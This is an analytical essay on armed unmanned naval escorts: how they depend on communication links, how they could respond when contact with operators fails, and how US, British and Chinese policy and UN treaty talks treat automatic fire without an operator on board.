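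Both arrangements need a working link. In August 2025 a global Starlink outage halted the operations of US Navy unmanned boats off California, according to *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026). Futurism's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing* reports that two dozen boats were cut off for nearly an hour. In tests that April, the network had trouble carrying data from several vessels at once. These were experimental boats on a commercial service, and a warship would normally carry more than one kind of radio.

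SpaceX advertises average uptime of more than 99.9%. At exactly 99.9%, the link would be down for just under nine hours a year, and a missile arriving at a random moment would have a one in a thousand chance of coming during an outage. But an enemy would choose when to attack. It would need to jam the link for only half a minute, and if it noticed an hour-long outage, it would have plenty of time to attack.

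The company that runs the link can also restrict it. Altman (2026) reported in October in *Major Ukrainian Arms Maker Rethinking Future Reliance On Starlink* that a lower speed limit on weapons using Starlink affected critical Ukrainian weapons, and that every alternative had massive drawbacks. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine's Starlink outage, experts say* that a Starlink outage in Ukraine annoyed allied governments that pay for American space services. A navy that cannot afford its own satellites may have to accept this dependence or keep its unmanned ships within radio range of crewed ones.

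### What should the ship do when nobody answers?

If an unmanned escort loses its link to its operators, it can hold fire, fire under rules they set beforehand, or accept orders from another ship. An opponent can try to exploit this choice by jamming the link, spoofing (sending false signals that look genuine), or provoking the escort into a response.

| The escort's response | What jamming gains | What spoofing gains | What provocation gains |
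|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | An undefended target | Little more than jamming does | Nothing |
| Fire under preset rules | Nobody can correct a mistake | A friend looks like an enemy, or an enemy like a friend | Wasted interceptors, or fire on a neutral aircraft |
| Pass control to another ship | Little, unless it blocks the second link too | A false controller, if the opponent can forge its credentials | Too many decisions for the new controller |

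Holding fire protects friendly aircraft and passing airliners. But it also lets an opponent with one jammer and one missile remove the escort and gain a clearer route to the destroyer. The escort would be least useful in a serious attack, because that is when jamming is most likely.

Preset rules keep the defence working when communications fail. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons, argues that they are increasingly critical because American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. However, jamming also cuts off information about friendly forces. In the earlier example of a jet with a dead transponder, a system following the rule would have fired unless somebody had marked the jet as friendly. Nobody can mark a jet as friendly for an escort that has lost contact, so an opponent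 could use a jammer to make the escort fire on its own side's aircraft.

Spoofed satellite navigation could have the same effect. The escort measures where a jet is relative to itself, then uses its own position to place the jet on a map. If false signals shift the escort's position by 10 km, a jet in the middle of a 5 km-wide safe corridor appears well outside it. A ship can check its position against inertial sensors and nearby coastlines, but only if its designers included those checks.

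Loose rules for firing would let an opponent provoke the escort cheaply. If four $50,000 decoys drew all eight of the escort's interceptors, and these were SM-6s, the opponent would spend $200,000 to use up about $32 million worth of missiles.

A narrow rule would remove much of this danger for the 900 m/s missile. Even fast fighter jets reach only about 400 m/s close to the sea, so a rule that covered only objects flying below 100 m and faster than 600 m/s towards the ship would include the missile but exclude airliners, helicopters, friendly jets and propeller-driven decoys. It would also exclude subsonic missiles, but those leave about 78 seconds to decide on one shot, which may be enough to reach another controller. The rule still depends on the radar measuring speed correctly, and *Jarrett*'s gun once fired at drifting chaff.

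Passing control to another ship keeps a person involved. Two ships with antennas 20 m high can communicate directly by radio over about 37 km, and a short, narrow-beam link is usually harder to jam than a satellite link. But the transfer cannot wait until a missile appears. If the escort takes five seconds to detect that its link has failed and five more to transfer control, a 15-second decision ends almost four seconds too late. The second ship's crew would need to receive the escort's radar picture continuously and know in advance when to take control.

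Controlling unmanned escorts from one ship makes that ship a more valuable target. If one destroyer controls six escorts with eight interceptors each, a hit that knocks out its control room can leave 48 interceptors on undamaged vessels unusable. When control passes between two ships, each crew might assume the other is in charge, or both might send orders.

A sensible design would probably combine the three responses. Control would pass down a fixed list of ships, and the narrow rule would remain in force throughout. If no ship on the list answered, the escort would hold its fire against any target the rule did not cover.

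The US Navy's statements in 2026 favour control from crewed ships. Gassler and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque told the Senate that manned platforms "will assure command and control" of unmanned systems in the hardest combat conditions. Trinque also said commanding officers will remain accountable for how the Navy uses its unmanned systems, according to Defense One's *Why the US can't copy Ukraine's robot navy* (2026). Leidos, which built *Seahawk*, said personnel from the carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* operated the vessel during the 2026 RIMPAC exercise, in a release cited in Bloomberg's *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first*.

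In February, Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer, introduced "Delegated Autonomy Levels", which will define what a crewed or unmanned unit may do without waiting for headquarters. Military Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026) explains that the level depends partly on how well the unit can sense the battle and work out what matters. The article does not give a level for firing interceptors after a link fails.

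The chain of command was also unsettled. Caudle was considering adding a commander for robotic systems to each carrier strike group's staff, alongside the existing commander for air and missile defence. He said he was not ready to publish a strategy for unmanned forces until he understood the command structure, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy weighs creating robotic autonomous systems commander amid unmanned push* (2026). Under this plan, an escort firing at a missile could fall under either officer, and the Navy would have to settle which one before an attack.

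That autumn, Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* discussed the loss of the controlling ship, after Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, announced the *Roosevelt* group's deployment with an unmanned vessel. "Imagine having more guns out there," Cao said. A week earlier, Caudle had warned that it would be much harder to repeat Ukraine's success with unmanned systems across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. No navy appears to have published an order of succession for armed unmanned ships, or said what the ships would do with their weapons if they lost contact with every controller. Secrecy is reasonable, since an opponent would plan around such rules, but it prevents outsiders from judging them.

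### Jobs the crew used to do

An unmanned ship lacks not only an operator but also the sailors who would clear a jammed gun or reload an empty magazine. Even with technicians on board, American Phalanx guns in the late 1990s were available at most 81% of the time. A second gun would help, but without repairs both guns would become less reliable as the voyage went on.

Designers have worked hardest on the engines and electrical systems. By January 2021, lawmakers who doubted this machinery had slowed the Navy's plan to put missile launchers on large unmanned vessels, according to USNI News' *Navy to Expand Land-Based Testing for Unmanned Vessels* (2021). The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* quotes a Leidos executive as saying that every mechanical and electrical system on *Seahawk* could run for months without maintenance or a crew.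 The article also reports that the vessel was unarmed when Leidos delivered it in 2021, so the claim does not cover a gun or a missile launcher.

Sailors on deck can also see a small boat that the radar has missed, smell smoke or notice that a fishing vessel has no nets out. Cameras can replace much of this, and infrared cameras show more at night than a lookout can see. But live video from several ships needs a lot of data capacity, which ran short in the April 2025 tests, and a person or a program still has to monitor it.

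When a boat comes too close, a crew can call it by radio, sound the horn, fire a flare or turn away. A remote operator can do most of these things through the ship's equipment. Interpreting the boat's response is harder, especially if the boat has no working radio and its crew is waving. Some jobs also require people to board another vessel. Trinque told the conference that a navy needs crewed ships to stop a blockade runner, as *Spruance* had just done.

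On a crewed ship, sailors fight fires and flooding after a hit. *Stark*'s crew saved their ship after two Exocets struck it. An unmanned ship can have automatic extinguishers and many watertight compartments, but it cannot send a team to plug an unexpected hole. Fewer hits may therefore put it out of action, which in Hughes's salvo model means that each missile that gets through does more harm.

Finally, a crew makes a ship hard to steal. In September 2026, CENTCOM said that Iranian boats had tried to take an 8 m Saildrone, an unmanned surveillance vessel, near the Strait of Hormuz. American forces destroyed two boats. Citing Axios, the news agency ANI reports that an American aerial drone fired two missiles, and that a US official said most of the people on the boats died and that they belonged to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats* (Toropin,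 2026) reports that Iranian state media described the boats as fishing vessels and said several fishermen were missing.

Neither account mentions a warning. Someone may have given one, but nobody was aboard the Saildrone to shout it or push the boarders off. A patrol boat's crew can resist in many ways without killing anyone, but the commander of an empty vessel may have to choose between losing it and calling in a missile. Water cannon, locked hatches and software that disables the ship could give the commander other options. These would be especially useful on a vessel carrying live interceptors, because the commander could not easily let an enemy tow it away.

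### Are the lives at risk all elsewhere?

Critics can argue that automatic fire is harder to justify on an unmanned ship. Automatic weapons sometimes hit the wrong target, and navies accept this because sailors might otherwise die. With no sailors on board, automatic fire protects only equipment, and saving equipment does not justify endangering people in a passing aircraft.

Past accidents support the claim that automatic fire can kill the wrong people. It is also reasonable to say that protecting sailors' lives is the main justification for it, although navies defend cargoes and missions too. Usually nobody will be on board an unmanned warship, but technicians may visit, and some optionally crewed vessels will sail with a few people.

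The argument's weakest assumption is that defensive fire protects only equipment. The escort is there to protect the destroyer. The missile may be heading past the escort towards the destroyer, and even if it is aimed at the escort, losing the escort leaves the destroyer more exposed to the next salvo.

As a rough calculation, suppose that each correct shot lowers the chance of a hit on the destroyer by five percentage points, and that a hit would kill 30 people. Each correct shot then saves 1.5 lives on average. If a wrong shot kills the two crew members of a friendly jet, automatic fire saves more lives than it takes as long as fewer than about 43% of shots are wrong. If a wrong shot kills 290 people in an airliner, the limit falls to about one shot in 200.

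These inputs are invented, and many people would object to adding up lives. The destroyer's sailors accepted some risk when they joined a navy, but the airline's passengers did not, which is a good reason to set a much stricter limit for civilian aircraft. Still, the calculation indicates that the justification depends on whether a crewed ship really needs the escort and whether an airliner could ever meet the firing rule's criteria.

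An unmanned ship patrolling alone fails the first of these conditions. Its automatic fire would save no lives directly, so the critics' argument seems right in that case. A navy could allow automatic fire only while the unmanned ship is guarding a crewed one. That rule would be easy to write into doctrine but harder to apply after a link failure, when the unmanned ship may no longer know where the crewed ship is.

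### Was there any judgement left to lose?

Supporters of unmanned warships argue that moving the operator ashore takes away very little, because an operator on board had almost no time to think when defending against a fast missile.

The claim about time holds for the 900 m/s missile, but not for a subsonic missile or a drone. *Hessen*'s crew had time to ask allied forces about the drone it was tracking. A remote operator would need a working link to see the same radar picture and make the same enquiries.

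Another flaw in the argument is that the operator's value lies mostly in decisions made before those last seconds. Horowitz describes two human judgements behind Phalanx's automatic fire, both of which can be made before a missile appears: a commander authorises its use to protect the ship, and an operator switches it to automatic. In the earlier accidents, too, the crews had their best chances of prevention before the last seconds.

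Staff ashore could do much of that preparation. They could write the rules, test them on a simulator and check the day's flight plans, perhaps with less fatigue than a ship's crew. They would need their link to the ship in the hours before an attack but not necessarily during it, so brief jamming would do less harm.

A long loss of contact is more serious because the settings go out of date. A ship at 25 knots moves 46 km in an hour. A no-fire sector that protected a friendly ship at noon may cover empty sea by one o'clock, while the ship is in the line of fire. The escort's radar can follow the friendly ship if it stays in view, but new arrivals would have no label. A navy could let the permission to fire expire after a set time without contact. But an opponent who learned that time could jam the link until the escort stopped defending itself, so the navy would have to weigh the risk of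 firing on old information against the risk of having no defence.

Remote staff also miss problems that people notice by living with the equipment, as *Gettysburg*'s sailors noticed the faults in their identification system. On an unmanned ship, the computer would have to record and report each failure, and somebody ashore would have to recognise the pattern. Computers are good at keeping records, so this loss may be temporary, provided the warning reaches whoever decides whether to fire.

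### Can an empty ship afford to be hit?

A third argument is that an unmanned ship could be safer for bystanders than a crewed one. Because it has no crew to protect, it could hold fire until a target was clearly identified, even if it sometimes waited too long and was hit.

The financial side of this argument is strong. Suppose that a contact is either a missile that will destroy the ship or a friendly jet worth about $60 million, and that *p* is the probability that it is a missile. Counting only equipment, firing makes sense if

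*p* × (value of the ship) > (1 − *p*) × (value of the jet)

This holds when *p* exceeds about 3% for a $2 billion destroyer and 60% for a $40 million unmanned vessel. Counting lives widens the gap, since the destroyer has about 300 people on board and the unmanned vessel has none. A navy that set both ships to fire on the same evidence would give up one of the clearest moral advantages of an unmanned ship, which is that it can wait for stronger evidence before firing.

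Waiting helps only if it brings better information. A friendly jet may turn, answer a call or fly past, and a slow drone gives the operator minutes to look at it through a camera. Waiting reveals much less about the supersonic missile, because its speed and height already identify it fairly well. The missile also comes 900 m closer each second, and after about 21 seconds an interceptor can no longer reach it in time. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for slower, more ambiguous targets, which were also involved in most of the accidents described earlier.

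Unmanned ships are not always expendable. Joshua Tallis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, told Military Times that many unmanned systems are cheaper than crewed ones but "not, per se, cheap". He said public estimates put the price of a Corsair, a small American sea drone, at about $1.1 million, and that the military has not settled how much value a vessel must deliver before its loss is acceptable. Whether a medium vessel is expendable also changes during a battle, because a navy may be able to lose the first of ten escorts but not the last one protecting a destroyer.

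An opponent who knows that an unmanned ship will wait before firing can destroy it more easily, because a ship that doesn't fire in time is no better off than an undefended one. If the ship is escorting a crewed destroyer, waiting also puts the people on board the destroyer at risk. A reasonable policy would let an unmanned ship wait longer than a crewed ship when only its own survival is at stake, but have it respond to a missile heading for the destroyer as the destroyer's own crew would.

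### When two unmanned forces meet

Attacks on unmanned vehicles have often drawn a mild response. In 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone, and in March 2023, Russian fighters damaged an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and forced it down. The United States did not retaliate with force in either case. In *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context*, Panter, a former US Navy officer, warns against expecting the same at sea. Panter argues that a belief in low risk could encourage states to send unmanned ships closer to an enemy's coast or defences, which the enemy might see as preparation for an attack.

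The war with Iran provides some evidence both for and against the idea that countries show restraint when a vessel has no crew. In September 2026, CENTCOM played down the loss of an underwater drone that Iran said it had captured, calling it an older, defective model with no sensitive data. Days later, American forces killed people to keep a Saildrone. Together, these responses show that the absence of a crew does not guarantee restraint, but they don't show what would happen in peacetime, because the two countries were already at war.

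It can also be hard to establish what happened. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had hit a Saildrone with hull number 5838 (Naval Today, *US Navy's USV hit in Strait of Hormuz, Iran reports*, 2026). A US official denied that an Iranian video showed an American Saildrone in flames (Barrett, *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV*, 2026). An unmanned ship has no crew to describe an attack, and its owner may want to keep its recordings secret.

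Panter adds that remote staff may struggle to tell a breakdown from a cyberattack, because nobody on board can examine the equipment. If an escort stops transmitting during a crisis, its owner has to decide within hours whether a cheap part failed or an enemy has begun disabling the fleet. The silence is more alarming when many ships use the same software, because the same attack could disable them too.

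When an unmanned ship behaves aggressively, an opponent cannot easily tell whether a commander ordered the action or the software did something its owner never intended. The opponent may not even know whether the ship is empty. Panter expects that, for years to come, some vessels that look unmanned will carry small crews, so an attack meant to destroy only equipment could kill people. A crew that sees a Corsair, a small sea drone, approaching also cannot know whether it has come to attack or to rescue someone. CENTCOM has confirmed that three Corsairs struck a naval maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas in July 2026, and that another had helped to rescue two Americans a month earlier.

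Automatic rules on both sides could escalate a small incident before anyone intervenes. Suppose one side's escort shoots down the other side's surveillance drone. The second side's unmanned ships are set to attack any vessel that fires on its drones, and one of them launches an anti-ship missile five seconds later. The first side's ships are set to attack any vessel that launches a missile, and they fire after another five seconds. Ten seconds after the first shot, both sides have missiles flying at each other's ships, while a person taking a typical 15 seconds to decide would still be considering the drone. Each rule might have looked defensive to the officers who wrote it, and neither side could have tested its rule against the other's because both were secret.

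Both sides could break this chain by limiting automatic fire to incoming missiles and drones and requiring a person to approve any attack on a ship. Phalanx in automatic mode can destroy a missile without attacking the vessel that launched it. That limit may become harder to keep on the new unmanned vessels, which Caudle describes as built for "scouting, screening, and striking". An SM-6 can defend against missiles or attack ships, so an opponent cannot tell from the launcher which targets the vessel is allowed to fire at without human approval.

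## What do weapons policies and treaty talks say about firing without an operator on board?

American policy allows an unmanned ship to defend itself with automatic fire. Since 2023 the Navy has not needed approval from the Pentagon's most senior officials for such a weapon, as long as an operator can step in and the weapon targets equipment rather than people. Britain and China appear to have published no rule for this case. At the United Nations, governments agreed only in November 2026 to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons in general.

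### Who has to approve the weapon

Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons, requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before military use. It does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. Under the 2023 text, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the official in charge of research for the first and the official in charge of purchasing for the second. They check that the design takes account of risks to anything that is not a target, that trained operators can switch the weapon's functions on and off, and that engineers can quickly reprogram a system that misbehaves.

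Some uses skip this senior review and follow the ordinary purchasing rules. The two versions of the directive differ most in what they exempt.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt, but on an unmanned platform they must not choose new targets if the link fails | Exempt if they have no autonomous mode |
| Supervised defence of a crewed ship | Exempt for "onboard" defence against time-critical or saturation attacks | Exempt for "onboard and/or networked" defence against the same attacks |
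| Supervised defence of an unmanned vessel | Senior review | Exempt, whatever the kind of attack |
| Targets allowed in supervised defence | Anything except humans | Materiel (military equipment) |
| Limits every engagement must respect | Time | Time and area |
| Waiver in urgent military need | Covers the senior review, except its legal part | Covers the whole senior review |

A Phalanx gun set to automatic on one of the Navy's new medium unmanned vessels would have needed senior approval under the Department of Defense's 2012 text, because the exemption for supervised defences covered only crewed ships and installations. Under the department's 2023 flow chart, a programme goes ahead under ordinary rules if the weapon is an operator-supervised system that defends unmanned vehicles or vessels against materiel.

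An exempt weapon still has to pass realistic tests and a legal review. The waiver does not remove the legal review either, because a separate paragraph requires it. The Pentagon's purchasing rules must also make programmes document why an exemption applies, before development and again before fielding. Outsiders seldom see any of this. The department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

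Horowitz told reporters that the 2023 rewrite was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). He said the department released it because it has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, does not regard a national policy as a substitute for binding international rules.

Horowitz's description is fair for the directive as a whole, because the central requirement in both texts is that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the change was substantial for unmanned ships, since it moved a class of weapons out of senior review.

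The new exemption is also looser than the one for crewed ships. A destroyer's automatic defences are exempt only when used for local defence against a time-critical or saturation attack. The exemption for unmanned vessels has no such limits, so it applies even when the target is a slow drone that an operator has ten minutes to examine. It should be the stricter of the two, because waiting to fire doesn't endanger a crew on an unmanned vessel.

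The three senior officials would look at how the Navy plans to use the gun on a ship with no crew to notice faults, as well as at the gun itself. Because the Navy has used the gun for decades, a defender of the clause could reasonably argue that the officials have little left to learn about the gun, but that argument doesn't cover its use without a crew.

### When the link fails

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that the weapons would not start choosing their own targets if the communications link degraded or failed. A launcher still waiting for orders when it lost its link could therefore not fire. The department made only administrative changes to the directive in 2017, so the rule stood until January 2023.

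Even then, the rule was not quite a ban, because it appeared in the list of uses exempt from senior review, and senior officials could still approve weapons outside that list. In practice, nobody could field a weapon that became autonomous when jammed without those officials knowing.

The 2023 text leaves this sentence out, though two other provisions partly cover the same ground. One is the general requirement that a weapon complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, stop or ask an operator for further input. This limits a weapon that is already engaging a target, but it is less clear how it would apply to a new incoming missile that appears an hour after the link went down.

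To be exempt, a semi-autonomous weapon must also have no autonomous mode. A launcher that normally waits for orders but picks its own targets when jammed has such a mode, so it loses that exemption. It might then qualify under the new exemption for defending unmanned vessels, but only if it counts as operator-supervised.

Whether a vessel still counts as supervised when its datalink is jammed depends on how one reads the definition, which requires a design that lets operators step in before unacceptable damage occurs, even after a failure. On one reading, only the design matters, so a vessel built with a good datalink and a stop command remains supervised during jamming.

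The directive's glossary supports the opposite reading. It lists "communications degradation" and "jamming" among the causes of failure. If operators must be able to intervene even during a failure, and jamming can cause one, then a weapon that keeps choosing targets while nobody can reach it does not meet the definition. This reading fits the directive's wording better. Under it, an unmanned ship would have to hold fire when it is cut off, pass control to another ship, or go through the senior review after all.

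A programme manager who wanted to avoid the review could still cite the phrase "unacceptable levels of damage". A vessel that carries eight interceptors and may fire only at very fast, very low objects can do limited harm before contact returns. The department must judge whether that harm is acceptable, and it does not appear to have published its view. The definition was much the same in 2012, but the lost-communications rule in force at the time settled the matter for semi-autonomous weapons.

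### Pilots, boat crews and the ship next door

The new exemption covers only "materiel targets". The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of materiel, which includes military aircraft and ships, so an enemy jet counts as materiel even though shooting it down may kill the pilot. The 2012 wording, which excluded "selecting humans as targets", leads to much the same result, because the weapon selects the aircraft rather than the person inside it.

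The exemptions from senior review depend on how the military intends to use a weapon. An airliner is not military equipment, but the risk of hitting one by mistake doesn't by itself make the review mandatory. Passengers have to rely on the testing requirements, the law of war and the rules of engagement for protection.

A crewed military speedboat also counts as materiel. The 2023 wording would therefore not require a senior review before the Navy set a gun on an unmanned vessel to fire by itself, under supervision, at boats like those that tried to seize a Saildrone near the Strait of Hormuz. The drafters may not have had this in mind, but limiting the clause to incoming missiles and drones would have ruled it out.

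The 2012 exemption for "onboard defense of manned platforms" did not cover an unmanned escort guarding a destroyer, because the escort's launcher is not on board the destroyer. The 2023 text adds "networked" defence, which seems to cover the escort. The stricter conditions would then apply too, so the defence must be local and the attack must be time-critical or a saturation attack.

The directive does not define "local" or "time-critical". If the escort is 20 km from the destroyer and a propeller-driven drone is ten minutes away, calling the attack time-critical would stretch the term. If the drone could be heading for either ship, the Navy could instead say that the escort was defending itself, since neither condition applies to self-defence.

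The directive's exemptions for defence allow a weapon to stop a missile automatically, but none covers an automatic attack on an enemy ship, including the one that launched the missile. Commanders need senior approval to use an exempt weapon for anything other than its exempt purpose, even if it can also attack ships, as an SM-6 can. Officials can still approve a weapon that attacks ships automatically, and in urgent cases the deputy secretary can waive the review.

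### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

The memorandum does not mention ships, and its general aims have conflicting implications for unmanned ones. It calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer barriers to deployment, which suggests a lighter review. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. An unmanned escort is not controllable in this sense while jamming cuts it off from its operators.

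Another passage requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. This standard is hard to meet for a vessel steered through a commercial satellite network, because a contract can stop the supplier from restricting the service but can't stop an enemy from jamming it. A navy that took the passage literally would have to give its vessels several independent links or let them fight without any.

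A week after the memorandum, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, and whether adversaries might deliberately trigger an accident so that an ally would close its bases to American forces. He also asked whether allies receive briefings when autonomous weapons are in or passing through their territory. The letter doesn't mention unmanned ships, but this question matters for them because they will need foreign ports and may sail through allied waters. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June.

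Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. For unmanned ships, a one-sentence update would settle the hardest question in the 2023 text by stating whether a weapon still counts as operator-supervised when its communications are jammed.

No revised directive appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so it is unclear whether the vessel exemption will stay or the lost-communications rule will return. The defence committees in Congress may know more, because a 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell them about any change to the directive within 30 days.

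The Pentagon's separate doctrine for choosing targets, revised in April 2026, foresees a move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones in which AI acts and a person monitors it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine as saying that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas.

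In the same report, a Pentagon official says that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Phalanx does both in automatic mode, so the statement can be correct only if "AI technologies" excludes weapons that follow fixed rules. Assurances about AI may therefore not apply to the guns and missiles most likely to defend an unmanned ship.

### What Congress might require

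The Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive, so several senators want to put limits into law. The most detailed proposal is the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It would write much of the directive's review process into law and require consistent monitoring of AI-enabled autonomous weapons after they are deployed. Each approval would last three years.

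For ship defence, however, the bill is in one way more permissive than the directive. Its list of exceptions is almost the same and includes supervised weapons that defend unmanned vessels. The directive exempts these weapons only from the senior review, and they must still meet its general standards for design and testing. The bill would exempt them from its general policy, monitoring duty and review, and also from its testing rules, which cover only systems subject to that policy.

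The directive and other laws would still require tests, and a ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgement would apply to every autonomous weapon. But the bill would not bring new scrutiny to an unmanned ship's missile defences.

Under one exception, the Pentagon could field a weapon without continuous human monitoring if the secretary had found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, had notified the congressional defence committees, and no committee had objected within 30 days. The Navy might use this exception for an escort that keeps defending itself while its communications are jammed. It could argue that a supervised escort is unreliable because jamming stops it from firing. It would be harder to show that the unsupervised escort is also safer, since nobody could send it information about friendly aircraft.

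On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that largely follows Coons and Reed's text. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft would require weapons to have operator supervision, a way to intervene or stop them, a fail-safe that enables manual control, and records of how they chose targets. It would also set up a repository for failures and near misses. The repository could be very useful at sea, where almost all publicly recorded incidents are accidents too serious to hide.

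The fail-safe requirement would be awkward for an unmanned ship because, if the link fails, nobody can control the ship manually until contact returns. The sensible fail-safe would then be to stop firing. However, the requirement may not apply to the ship's defences if the final law keeps the exceptions in Coons and Reed's bill.

The committee also adopted language from Senator Mark Kelly that requires "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, as Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reports. Responsibility is easier to guarantee than control, because a commander who sent a ship to sea with a particular set of rules can be responsible for it even when it is out of contact and the commander can't stop it from firing.

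Liang reports that the Pentagon's test office would have to check that these weapons work in realistic conditions, while the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, requiring it to update its policy and consider many of the same issues.

None of this was law by late November. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the defence bill's future as uncertain and politically complicated, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers. House and Senate negotiators were still working on a joint text later that month, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

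### British and Chinese policy

British policy has no equivalent of the American list of exemptions and leaves more to judgement. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can mean supervising the system in real time or setting its limits in advance. As an example, the ministry argues that a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may need defences that open fire faster than a person could react.

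This wording allows automatic fire on a crewed ship and does not make it conditional on having a crew. An unmanned escort could satisfy the policy even after losing its link to operators, if the ministry accepted that carefully setting its rules before it sailed was enough human involvement for that context. The policy gives no test for deciding this. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined.

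A flexible standard could treat a missile at 900 m/s differently from a fishing boat, which the American exemption for unmanned vessels does not do. But it gives engineers few specific requirements to design for, and the Royal Navy wants its first unmanned escorts at sea within a year or so.

China has supported a ban on some autonomous weapons since 2018, but its definition of them is very narrow. In papers to the UN talks, it has described unacceptable weapons as those that are lethal, operate without human control throughout their mission, cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

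Hardly any navy would want the kind of autonomous weapon China proposes to ban. A Type 1130 gun on a Chinese destroyer has an off switch and follows fixed rules. Even on an unmanned ship whose communications were jammed, the gun would lack at least two of the features that define the banned category, since its rules don't change and it doesn't fire indiscriminately. China can therefore support its proposed ban without giving up any known ship defence. Its other category, acceptable autonomous weapons, is the one that matters for unmanned warships, but China has offered only general principles about human responsibility and few specifics for it.

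| Policy | May an unmanned ship fire automatically in its own defence? | What if it loses its link? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2012 | Only with senior approval | A semi-autonomous weapon must not choose new targets |
| United States, 2023 | Yes, if an operator supervises it and the target is materiel | Unclear, but the wording favours senior review |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | Yes, with human involvement suited to the context | Preset limits might be enough |
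| China's position in UN talks | Probably, since the proposed ban is so narrow | Probably unaffected |

### Missile defence in the treaty proposals

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons have never made ship defences their main target. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), the report that helped to start the campaign, Human Rights Watch classed systems like Phalanx as automatic rather than fully autonomous weapons, although it saw them as a step towards full autonomy. Most serious proposals would regulate missile defence rather than ban it, though opponents of a treaty often cite it as something a ban would take away.

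The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of war, set out the best-known version in 2021. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and those designed or used to attack people. All other autonomous weapons would face limits on their targets, on how long, where and on what scale they operate, and on the situations in which forces use them. Users would also have to supervise them and be able to intervene in time.

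A Phalanx gun on a crewed destroyer meets these limits fairly well. It fires at missiles, which are military objects by nature, and it opens fire within about 3.6 km of the ship. The crew can switch it on for a few minutes when an attack is likely, and someone supervises it while it runs.

The same limits would be much harder to meet on an unmanned ship that patrols alone with long-range interceptors. Missiles with a range of 200 km cover about 3,000 times the area within which Phalanx opens fire. The ship's automatic mode might stay on for weeks, because nobody is aboard to judge when an attack is likely. The ICRC also suggests using autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present, but a circle 400 km across in the Gulf or the South China Sea will nearly always contain airliners. Human supervision would depend on a communications link, which an enemy would want to cut.

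These limits would not rule out unmanned escorts. A navy could meet most of them by using short-range interceptors, allowing the ship to fire only at fast, low-flying objects, and having its permission to fire expire after a set time without contact with an operator. The escort would then protect a smaller area, and its permission would sometimes expire when it needed to defend itself. Treaty negotiators would in effect have to decide how much protection they are willing to make navies give up.

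Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. The expert group's 2025 drafts broadly described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. This would include Phalanx in automatic mode, with or without a crew nearby. Like the ICRC's plan, the drafts would ban weapons that nobody could use lawfully and place limits on the rest. They had no separate rule for weapons on unmanned ships.

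The UN Secretary-General and the head of the ICRC had asked for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Many states supported some kind of agreement. In December 2024, 166 voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject, and only three, including Russia, voted against. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so any of them can veto an agreement, including those with the most advanced weapons.

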